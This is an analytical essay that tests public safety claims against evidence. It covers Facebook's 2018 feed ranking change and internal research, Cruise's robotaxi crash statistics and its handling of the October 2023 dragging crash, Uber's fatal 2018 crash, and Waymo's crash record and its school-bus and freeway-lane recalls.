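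Political parties in several European countries made similar complaints to Facebook researchers, who described them in a report of April 1, 2019. One Polish party estimated that the change had shifted its posts from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties said that they tried not to attack their opponents but that "you use what works."

Politicians have a motive to blame an algorithm for negative campaigning, and outside data only partly support that explanation. A Washington Post article carried by Stars and Stripes (2021) reported an analysis by Dominik Batorski, a founder of the analytics firm Sotrender, in which negative posts by Polish parties seemed more likely to get many shares after 2018. But the opposition party Civic Platform had already become more negative in 2015, when it lost elections, and the governing Law and Justice party became more positive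 on its main page after 2018. Batorski looked only at official pages, where parties may behave better than they do elsewhere.

Staff traced much of the trouble to reshares. Each reshare can carry a post further from its author, to people who neither know nor follow them. According to internal figures quoted by Social Media Today, 38% of views of misinformation links and 65% of views of misinformation photos came after at least two reshares, compared with about 20% of views of posts by Facebook pages in general. Unlike the complaints from publishers and parties, this evidence came from Facebook's own records of what people had seen.

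The documents probably make Facebook look worse than a random sample of its internal documents would. Haugen was trying to expose harm, and staff write more memos about problems than about things that work. But by the spring of 2019, several kinds of evidence supported the same conclusion, and Facebook's own researchers had gathered most of it.

### Which repairs Facebook made

In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares," meaning posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original author. Staff later focused on a part of the formula called downstream MSI, which raised a post's score if the system predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would share or comment on it. Early tests showed that reducing this boost for political and health posts reduced false content. Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020.

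Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then asked Zuckerberg to extend it to other kinds of posts. In an April 2020 memo she told colleagues that he was open to testing the idea but did not think Facebook could "go broad." She added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook had adopted MSI as a stand-in for what was good for users, and a material loss in MSI was now a reason not to repair the feed, even though the repair was meant to address faults in MSI.

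The narrower version of the repair did not apply to political posts that Facebook's software failed to recognize as political. *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an undated internal Facebook document, noted that the software missed many such posts in countries at risk of violence. Staff planned a month-long test of three possible remedies in most of the highest-risk countries, excluding the United States. One would remove downstream MSI for all posts, and the other two would slow or limit reshares. Facebook had already limited reshares in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia, and staff said that this had reduced inflammatory content there.

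In 2019, data scientists at Facebook found that angry emoji reactions were much more common on misinformation and other harmful posts. That April, Facebook began to demote posts that drew a disproportionate number of them, but the documents do not show how widely or with what effect. Staff also proposed giving safer emojis, such as "love," more points than angry ones, but Facebook dropped that plan at the last minute. A staff member later wrote that "the voice of caution won out" because the company did not want to treat different emotions differently. The worry had some basis, since another employee had pointed out that anger can be essential to protests against corrupt governments.

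Facebook had cut all reaction emojis from five points to four in 2018, and in 2020 it cut them to one and a half. In September 2020 it reduced the angry reaction to zero. By then research had found that people disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts. Staff also considered public relations, asking the communications team whether zero or half a point would be more "externally defendable." Afterwards, company data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and that their activity on Facebook did not fall. The feared trade-off did not exist in this case, though it might still have existed for downstream MSI, a different part of the formula.

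Fear of political criticism may also have delayed fixes to the feed. In *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin used other leaked documents to argue that Facebook had dropped changes for that reason. The company denied withholding changes because of their effect on any one party.

### Facebook's reply

Facebook defended the 2018 change in an internal memo in autumn 2021, *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*. It repeated that research on well-being had been a main reason for the change. It also argued that Facebook could not be the chief cause of political polarization, because polarization in the United States began decades before social media and had fallen in some countries where many people used Facebook.

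Facebook's researchers had warned that the formula gave publishers and political parties a reason to post angrier material, which could be true even if Facebook had little to do with the long rise of polarization. The argument about polarization is therefore a good answer to a claim they had not made. The memo partly conceded their point, saying that people were now more likely to see the posts of a "rogue uncle" with extreme views.

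It also emphasized Facebook's tools for limiting harmful posts and reported that hate speech made up about 0.05% of what people saw. Most insults and misleading headlines are not hate speech, so the figure leaves out much of what staff were worried about. The tools had not always worked. In 2019 a data scientist found that scores had no upper limit. Most posts scored a few hundred, but a few scored as high as a billion, and Facebook's usual penalty of halving the score left them at the top of the feed.

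Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, offered a more modest defense. He said that people will find ways to exploit any ranking formula, and that Facebook had a team to find and reduce the damage. He was probably right about formulas in general, but the team still needed permission to reduce the damage it had found.

### What the 2020 election experiments tested

The best public evidence about the feed's effects comes from experiments that academics and Meta researchers ran together during the 2020 US election. *Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes one that removed all reshared posts from the feeds of randomly chosen users who had agreed to take part, while others kept their usual feeds for comparison. After three months, the users without reshares had seen much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources,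 and knew less about current events. Their political opinions and polarization had not detectably changed.

A companion paper in Science tested a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, in an experiment with over 20,000 Facebook users. Users given the chronological feed spent much less time on the site and saw fewer uncivil posts, but they saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. Their attitudes did not measurably change. Attitudes also did not measurably change in a third experiment, published in Nature, in which users saw about a third less content from people and pages on their own political side.

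The reshare result supports Facebook's staff about content and its executives about attitudes, at least over three months. It does not establish what the 2018 change did, because none of the experiments brought back the 2017 formula, and Facebook had ranked posts long before MSI. The experiments also changed the feeds of individual users while publishers and parties kept writing for everyone else. If the formula had made political posts angrier in general, both groups would have seen the angrier posts, and the experiments, like Facebook's A/B tests, would have missed the effect.

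The evidence about the supply is weaker. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes a study of posts by local US political parties. Total shares of Republican posts doubled relative to Democratic ones in the first half of 2019, even though the Democrats posted more often. The shift began toward the end of 2018, months after Facebook announced the change, and the researchers said the cause was difficult to know.

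Researchers later disputed the feed that the experiments used for comparison. Around the election, Facebook introduced emergency limits on posts that might break its rules, which it called "break glass" measures, and kept some of them until February 2021. In a 2024 response in Science, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues argued that these measures had reduced misinformation in the ordinary feed during the chronological experiment. Readers could then wrongly conclude that Facebook's usual ranking protected people from misinformation better than a chronological feed would. The objection is strongest for the comparison of what people saw. It isn't evidence that either feed changed anyone's opinions, but it does mean the experiment tested an unusually cautious version of Facebook.

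Meta may have better evidence about the formula itself. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, lists a leaked file containing a survey of a "holdout" from 2018. In a holdout, a company keeps some users on an older version to compare them with everyone else over a longer period. That is closer to the right comparison, although it would also miss changes in what publishers write.

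### The trials over harm to young users

The election experiments measured political attitudes, but Zuckerberg's assurance was about well-being, which recent lawsuits address more directly. In 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child, and awarded $6 million, according to NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026). The jury decided that Meta had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being, according to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). A judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and both companies appealed in July.

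The verdict contradicts Meta's general claim to care about users' well-being, but it concerns designs that kept a young person on the platforms, not the 2018 weights. An allegation in a separate case is more relevant to what Zuckerberg said about research. In a court filing made public in November 2025, US school districts described a 2020 internal Meta study, known as Project Mercury, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The districts accused Meta of ending the research and keeping the result from the public. Meta replied that it had stopped the study because the method was flawed. People who know they are giving up Facebook may well expect to feel better, so the result could be partly a placebo effect. But the Michigan experiment that Facebook had publicized in 2017 had similar limits, and its participants spent only 10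 minutes on the site.

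## Cruise's driverless cars in San Francisco

Unlike Zuckerberg, the robotaxi company Cruise stated its claims as percentages and explained how it had calculated them. Cruise, owned mostly by General Motors (GM), began offering driverless rides in San Francisco in September 2021 and charging for them in June 2022.

### What Cruise claimed

In 2023, Cruise compared its first million driverless miles with human driving in similar conditions. It reported 54% fewer collisions overall, 92% fewer in which its car was the main contributor, and 73% fewer with a meaningful risk of injury. The company concluded that its cars had outperformed the average human driver in San Francisco "by a large margin," although it admitted that it would need many millions more miles for real statistical power.

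Cruise's advertising was blunter. Dnistran (2023) reported in *Cruise Ad Saying Humans Are Terrible Drivers Draws Criticism* that the company ran a full-page advertisement that July in the New York Times and several local newspapers. In it, Cruise called humans "terrible drivers" and described its own cars as "designed to save lives." The second phrase describes Cruise's intention, so no crash could disprove it. Posky reported in *Cruise Ad Insults Human Drivers, Gets Criticized* that Joan Claybrook, a former head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, accused the company of using road deaths to promote an unproven product.

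Executives repeated the comparison even after the crash of October 2, 2023. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, told analysts later that month that Cruise's cars had "far fewer collisions than human drivers" (Hull and Welch, 2023).

### How Cruise built its human benchmark

The usual national figure is one reported collision for every 515,000 miles. Cruise reasonably objected that many minor collisions go unreported and that collisions are more frequent in cities than on rural roads. So Cruise and GM worked with research institutes at the University of Michigan and Virginia Tech to measure the collision rate in conditions closer to Cruise's own.

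Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* estimated that human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco had 64.9 crashes per million miles, or about one every 15,400 miles. The estimate was based on 5.6 million miles of driving between 2016 and 2018, excluding some faster roads. Instruments in the cars detected crashes, and a statistical model corrected for the ones the instruments missed.

The researchers calculated only that overall rate, and Cruise calculated the other two. It counted 66 crashes severe enough to carry a meaningful risk of injury, or 11.8 per million miles. It assumed that human drivers were the main contributor to half of their crashes, which is sensible because most crashes involve two vehicles. For its own cars, however, Cruise examined each collision and decided who had contributed more, although it had an obvious interest in the answer.

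Five days before the crash, Cruise updated its percentages in *Two-year study focuses on driving behavior of ridehail drivers in San Francisco* (2023). The last column of the table shows how many collisions those percentages imply for Cruise's first million miles.

| Type of collision | Human drivers, per million miles | Cruise's claim | Implied number for Cruise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All collisions | 64.9 | 65% fewer | 23 |
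| Driver or car was the main contributor | 32.5 | 94% fewer | 2 |
| Meaningful risk of injury | 11.8 | 74% fewer | 3 |

Cruise's cars had been in 36 collisions. The company adjusted for contacts that its sensors could detect but a human driver would not have reported, which probably explains why it left out 13 of them. Cruise's cars had three collisions with a risk of injury, while human drivers would have had about 12. If the cars had been no safer than human drivers, the chance of three or fewer would have been about 0.3%, so luck is a poor explanation for the difference. But because three is a small number, the true reduction could have been anywhere from about 25% to 95%.

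Outside evidence also gave Cruise some support. Newsio (2023) carried an article by the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who had read the crash reports of Cruise and its rival Waymo a month before the October crash. The companies had reported 102 crashes in roughly six million driverless miles. Most were at low speed, and most seemed to be the other driver's fault, especially in Waymo's case. Cruise had much better evidence for its claim about collisions than Microsoft had for Tay, although ride-hail drivers from 2016 to 2018 are not quite "the average human driver."

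### What five million miles could show about deaths

Cruise went further and suggested that its cars would save lives. It cited a projection by RAND, a research organization, that self-driving cars only 10% safer than the average human driver could prevent 600,000 US deaths over 35 years. Cruise said it appeared "on track to far exceed" that benefit.

By October 2023, Cruise's cars had driven a little over five million miles without killing anyone. By the rule of three, that put their death rate below 3 per 5 million miles, or 60 per 100 million, with 95% confidence. The human rate in the United States that year was 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, according to NHTSA. Cruise's record was therefore consistent with a death rate up to about 48 times the human rate. Cruise would have needed about 240 million miles without a death to show that its cars were no deadlier than human drivers.

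A fleet as deadly as the average American driver would have had a 94% chance of driving five million miles without a death, and a fleet ten times as deadly would still have had a 53% chance. The national death rate also includes highways and rural roads, where crashes happen at higher speeds. The rate for human drivers on San Francisco's streets is probably lower, so Cruise would have needed even more miles to show that its cars matched it.

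### The crash of October 2, 2023

After the crash, Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine Cruise's dealings with regulators, and Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) published both reports, with parts of Exponent's blacked out. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two reports' timelines and adds a safety engineer's analysis.

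At about 9:29 p.m. the robotaxi, which had no passengers, was waiting at a red light in downtown San Francisco. A human-driven Nissan was in the lane to its left, also waiting. When the light turned green, both cars set off across the intersection.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | What happened | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | A woman steps into the crosswalk on the far side, against a "Do Not Walk" signal | 5.5 mph |
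| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane and soon pauses in the Nissan's, with oncoming traffic ahead of her | 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, about 21 feet ahead of it | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi begins to brake and steer right | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her, and its left front wheel then runs over her | 18.6 mph |
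| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It moves off again with her underneath | up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, about 20 feet further on | 0 |

The Nissan's driver fled. The woman survived with serious injuries.

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. Koopman is more critical and notes that the robotaxi could have avoided her by braking the moment she landed in its lane. Exponent's calculation supports this, but only if the software needed no time to recognize her, which is a very demanding standard.

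Koopman's criticism of the earlier seconds is stronger. The robotaxi sped up by 8 mph while the woman was crossing its own lane, because its software predicted that she would be out of the lane in time. That may have broken a California rule about taking care near pedestrians in crosswalks. Almost five seconds before the impact, the software's predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan were also consistent with a collision. But the software did not account for two other road users hitting each other, so the robotaxi did not slow down. Companies often promote self-driving cars for their sensors and quick reactions, so it is awkward to defend one by citing a human driver's reaction time.

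### Why the car moved again

Cruise had programmed its cars to respond to a collision according to its severity and location. After some collisions, the car would make an emergency stop. After less serious ones, it would pull over to the outermost lane to avoid blocking traffic. Engineers call the intended result a "minimal risk condition." Pulling over makes sense after a light scrape, and people in San Francisco had complained about stranded Cruise cars blocking streets and emergency crews. Koopman suggests that such criticism may have influenced the design.

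The software chose the wrong response because it misjudged where the woman was. Just before the impact, the car's body hid most of her from its lidar, the laser sensors it used to locate objects. Only her raised leg was in view, bent toward the next lane, and the software classified the collision as a side impact. It then directed the car to pull over. The car was already in the outermost lane, but because of an error in its map, the software did not classify that lane as a place to stop.

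The maneuver did not account for a person trapped under the car. Cruise had not required the software to locate the person or wait for remote staff before moving the car. The car stopped for only a twentieth of a second before moving again, and remote staff, who connected within five seconds, found it already moving. It finally stopped because one wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, which the software treated as a fault. Otherwise it might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

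When choosing a response, Cruise's software treated every object that was not a vehicle as a person. The car drove off even though its software was already handling the collision as one with a person, so the mistake was not simply a failure to recognize a human being. Even Exponent, which was sympathetic about the first impact, wrote that an alert human driver would not have continued without investigating.

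Cruise's published comparison counted collisions and did not measure what its cars did afterwards, so none of this contradicts it. Cruise defined its car as the main contributor only if it contributed more to the collision than the other party. The Nissan caused this collision, so the dragging could have happened without adding to the count behind "94% fewer." A former self-driving car executive told Luu, who published detailed notes on the reports, that the main advantage of current systems is that they never get tired or drink, and called their peak performance "subhuman." Such a car could easily do better than human drivers on average and still do something that almost no human driver would do.

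### Warnings before the crash

In July 2022, GM Authority (2022) reported a whistleblower's claim that Cruise's service had not been ready to launch. In August 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) told Cruise to halve its fleet after a robotaxi collided with a fire truck and a passenger was hurt.

A month after the October crash, the news site The Intercept published material from Cruise's internal safety documents. Jalopnik's *Cruise Knew Its Robotaxis Struggled To Detect Children* and The Daily Beast's *Cruise Kept Driverless Cars on the Road Despite Issues Detecting Children* both describe a test in which a car detected a child-sized dummy but still hit it at 28 mph. Newsio (2023) quotes another document's warning that the cars "may not exercise additional care around children." According to one safety memo, Cruise had reduced its daytime driving to avoid encountering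 children. Blue Mountain Eagle's *General Motors' Cruise defends itself from recent allegations* quotes The Intercept's report that the cars also "struggled to detect large holes in the road." The Intercept had seen video of one driving right up to a construction pit with workers inside.

Cruise denied that its cars were failing to detect children or take proper care around them. It acknowledged that in simulations its cars had sometimes briefly lost track of children at the roadside, but said it had fixed the problem and had never seen it on public streets. Erik Moser, its director of communications, said its driverless cars had "always performed higher than a human benchmark." That did not address the concerns in the documents, because a fleet that rarely encounters children can have a good overall record and still be dangerous to them.

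These documents show that Cruise's staff knew of serious weaknesses while the company was advertising its cars as lifesaving. But they would not have helped anyone predict the October crash, because the woman was an adult, the software had tracked her correctly until the Nissan hit her, and the most damaging fault was in the car's response to a collision. Nothing published so far shows that anyone at Cruise had warned about that response.

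### What staff knew afterwards

Contractors were the first people at Cruise with evidence of the dragging. According to notes from a later internal review, one remote operator saw the woman land on the hood and could "see and hear the bumps," while another saw the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not interview either of them, and Fortune (2024) noted that it was still unclear exactly what the remote team saw. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the car had moved. The photographs were in a company database by 2:23 a.m., but Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that any Cruise employee understood that night that the car had dragged the woman.

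Senior staff concentrated on correcting early news reports that blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan. At 3:45 a.m. Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, wrote in a 77-person internal channel that the car had driven forward again after stopping. More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. meeting where participants discussed the dragging. At 6:45 a.m. the senior leaders decided not to correct their public statement. Well into the afternoon, press staff were still telling reporters that the car had come to "a complete stop immediately after impacting" the woman, which was accurate only for the first 1.78 seconds.

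Cruise's engineers asked that day whether the company should take its cars off the road until it had a fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and his chief operating officer refused. Vogt called the crash an extremely rare "edge case," and both cited the fleet's overall safety record. That record was reasonable evidence of how often the cars crashed. But the engineers had found a fault in every car, and the fleet's five million miles had hardly tested it because they included very few serious collisions.

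Cruise staff planned to show regulators a 45-second video that included the dragging, then wait for questions. Before the meeting with NHTSA, a company lawyer called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly." Wood then played the video over a poor home internet connection, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Someone at the meeting remarked that the last thing anyone would want to do was move with a pedestrian underneath, although participants disagree about who said it. After a similar meeting with the DMV, a Cruise employee wrote that "we're kind of lucky they didn't ask." City officials, who saw the video clearly that afternoon, immediately asked about the dragging.

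Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging, although the regulator required details of what happened after a crash. A paralegal prepared them with little oversight, but a lawyer and Moser approved the text of the first. The third report, filed a month after the crash, included the dragging.

### Who was to blame, and what it cost

Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. It did not find that the evidence established an intent to mislead regulators, which is weaker than finding that there was no such intent. The firm was working for Cruise and GM, did not interview the regulators and relied heavily on employees' recollections. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports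 present Cruise as favorably as possible.

Cruise uploaded the full video to NHTSA within hours of their meeting, which is good evidence against a cover-up. But in November 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Given that admission, I find it hard to attribute the written reports to poor coordination alone.

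The other penalties were also small for a company of GM's size. NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million for the incomplete reports. California's utilities commission, which licenses paid rides, could have fined Cruise a similar amount. Cruise offered $75,000, according to Fortune (2024), and paid $112,500.

Losing permission to operate was much more expensive. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023, and Cruise stopped driving nationwide and recalled 950 cars to change their software. Vogt resigned, and Cruise reported that nine other people, including leaders from its legal and safety teams, left that December. The company also cut about a quarter of its workforce. GM stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. However, *GM says its self-driving cars will eventually double as robotaxis* (Popa, 2026) reports that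 a GM executive expects the company's privately owned self-driving cars to serve as robotaxis eventually.

### Uber's fatal crash in 2018

Uber had relied on a different safeguard, a human operator behind the wheel. On the night of March 18, 2018, one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, which it needed to predict her path. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks.

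The operator was supposed to catch such failures, but she was looking at her phone. The board named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor.

Five days earlier Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, had warned executives in an email later published by the news site The Information. Miller wrote that the cars were routinely in accidents and should not be hitting things every 15,000 miles. That is close to the crash rate Cruise later reported for human ride-hail drivers, but Uber's cars had a trained operator ready to take over. Miller blamed the operators' behavior as well as the technology. Unlike the Cruise documents about children and holes, Miller's email identified the weakness that soon mattered, but the executives had only five days to act on it.

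## Waymo's crash statistics and the failures outside them

Waymo, a sister company of Google that competed with Cruise in San Francisco, also claims that its driverless cars crash less than human drivers. It has far more evidence than Cruise had. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, more than 50 times Cruise's total. But in the past year, Waymo's cars have repeatedly driven past stopped school buses and into closed freeway lanes.

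### What Waymo claims

On its safety data page, Waymo compares its crash record in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta with the crashes that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The comparison includes crashes that were the other driver's fault, so it avoids the judgments about blame that weakened one of Cruise's figures.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
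|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences, and may be off by a crash or two. The intervals use the standard formula for counts of rare events. They account for chance but treat the human benchmark as exact, and errors in that benchmark are the bigger concern at this mileage.

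The result has also been stable. A peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's researchers found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of automated driving systems. Highways News' *Waymo publishes data suggesting its robotaxis are almost four times safer* reports a 73% reduction at about 22 million miles. Waymo then reported 82% at 170 million miles and again at 220 million (Waymo, 2026). These totals overlap, and the method has changed. But if the reduction had been only 70% over the latest 100 million miles, the overall figure would have dropped to about 78%.

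The most recent peer-reviewed paper, by Kusano and colleagues in 2025, covers 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that the paper found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer crashes at intersections.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo calculates a crash benchmark for human drivers from police crash records and estimates of total miles driven in the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crowded districts have more crashes. The benchmark differs greatly between cities, at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

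The next step corrects for crashes that are not reported to the police. Waymo must report to NHTSA any crash with an alleged injury, but the agency estimates that about 32% of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported. Waymo therefore raises the human rate, in effect dividing it by 0.68. Without this correction, the estimate for human drivers would be about 696 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and Waymo's reduction would be 74%, so the conclusion does not depend on the correction. Waymo does not apply it to the other two rows of the table.

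Waymo also has to measure its own crash rate and the human crash rate in the same way. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash per 200 miles driven, or one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Waymo uses the second rate, which is right for a fleet that mostly collides with other people's cars. Police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so a critic who used the first rate for human drivers would make them look almost twice as safe as they are.

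Finally, Waymo leaves out crashes in which its car was untouched or legally parked. This matches police data, which omit such vehicles too, but it would hide any tendency of robotaxis to make other drivers swerve into each other.

### Objections to the benchmark

Average human drivers include people who are drunk, looking at their phones or driving old cars, so a sober driver in a new car is a harder standard. Waymo replies that it wants to measure the effect on today's roads, and that nobody knows how many miles sober drivers cover. It has a better answer about old cars, because a study of insurance claims with the reinsurer Swiss Re found that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

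Another objection is that a robotaxi has no driver to injure and often no passengers. Waymo replies convincingly that its cars' airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell by as much as injury crashes did.

The benchmark does not adjust for time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night. None of the cities gets much snow. According to Quartz (2026), analysts have also objected that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. This limits where the result applies but doesn't make it wrong for the streets where Waymo operates.

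Waymo's record is weaker on front-to-rear crashes. Its cars had 88 that caused injuries, against 169 expected, a reduction of only 48%. These crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's total. Human drivers may be running into robotaxis that brake unexpectedly. Waymo correctly points out that its total includes such crashes, but it does not publish who was at fault.

Waymo chose the method and did the calculations, so independent checks are valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the institute found 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers had, but a higher rate than theirs in Austin. Waymo's own figures for Austin, which run to June 2026, show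 84% fewer injury crashes. The two studies cover different periods and different kinds of crash, so both could be right. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids the mileage problem by comparing the mix of crash types, and its results also agree in direction with Waymo's.

### What the mileage shows about deaths

Waymo does not compare deaths separately because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. At the 2023 national rate of 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, Waymo's 271.3 million miles would be expected to include about 3.4 deaths. Even with no deaths, the rule of three would only put the true rate below about 1.1 per 100 million miles, slightly under the national rate. A single death would raise that limit to about 1.7. The national rate is also a poor comparison for city driving, as it was for Cruise.

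As further evidence, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its car in place of each driver. The simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the initiating driver, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The first result is unsurprising because the software does not speed and cannot be impaired by alcohol. Reconstructing human crashes also cannot reveal crashes that only a robotaxi would cause.

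### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars often stopped or slowed for such a bus and then drove on too early.

Waymo explained why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had programmed the cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars then calculated that they were blocking the school bus and moved out of its way. As with Cruise's pullover maneuver, a feature meant to keep traffic moving caused the problem.

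Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on September 22. On the same day, someone filmed a Waymo in Atlanta driving around a bus near children getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17 and, in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), judged it highly likely that there had been earlier cases. Waymo's engineers found the cause that month, and the company updated its cars between November 5 and 17. Waymo noticed the problem quickly but took eight weeks to finish updating its cars, which kept driving at school times in the meantime.

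Waymo vehicles received 12 traffic citations for school bus safety violations. The Austin school district counted 19 violations, including one while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Schools in Atlanta recorded six more. Waymo reported no collisions.

School Bus Fleet reports that in October Waymo called driving safely around children one of its "highest priorities." The company told the Austin district that software updates would stop its cars from illegally passing school buses. The Robot Report describes a letter in which the district counted five violations after that assurance, although some of those cars may not have had the update yet. The district asked Waymo to stop driving while buses picked up and dropped off children. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal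 school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused and said it believed the fixes were sufficient. When Waymo announced a recall of 3,067 cars that December, its chief safety officer cited its low rate of pedestrian injuries. That rate was relevant to Waymo's overall safety but did not show whether the cars would now wait for buses.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how a Waymo with the updated software passed a school bus in Austin on January 12, 2026. The car stopped for the bus and sent a remote worker a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No," and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

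In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry covering 2,895 cars, because most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo said the repair was complete. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had received no school bus citation since March. The reply suggests some improvement, though a car can pass a bus without receiving a citation.

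Waymo's assurance that it had fixed the problem was close to an absolute claim about one behavior, so these few later violations were enough to refute it. In December 2025, Waymo made a more careful comparative claim that the updates had "meaningfully improved" performance (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*). The January violation came from a human mistake, so the update may even have fixed the original fault. The comparative claim could still be true, but judging it would require knowing how many buses Waymo's cars met before and after the update.

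### Closed freeway lanes

The freeway failures began in April 2026, when six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it made operational changes. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo's safety committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again.

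Waymo recalled 3,871 cars. It explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the cars had sometimes failed to recognize a construction zone, or had put avoiding other hazards ahead of staying out of one. The new software would recognize the zones better, give them more priority and slow the cars inside them. Waymo began returning to freeways on June 25. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* found no reports of injuries.

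Waymo's cars were in eight more incidents involving closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). If Waymo's monitoring worked as quickly as it had in May, the company knew by early November that the problem had returned. On November 9, three cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another car briefly drove onto the shoulder to try to get around police who were slowing traffic.

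On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, finding that they posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Safety problems had already halted its California freeway rides once that year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

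Waymo filed two recalls on November 19, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. The first concerned incidents involving closed freeway lanes. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from them, but at the end of November its only remedy was still to keep its cars off freeways. The second concerned police officers and others who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's signals and then lost sight of the officer. The article mentions no injury. Waymo had finished the update for this second recall on November 6.

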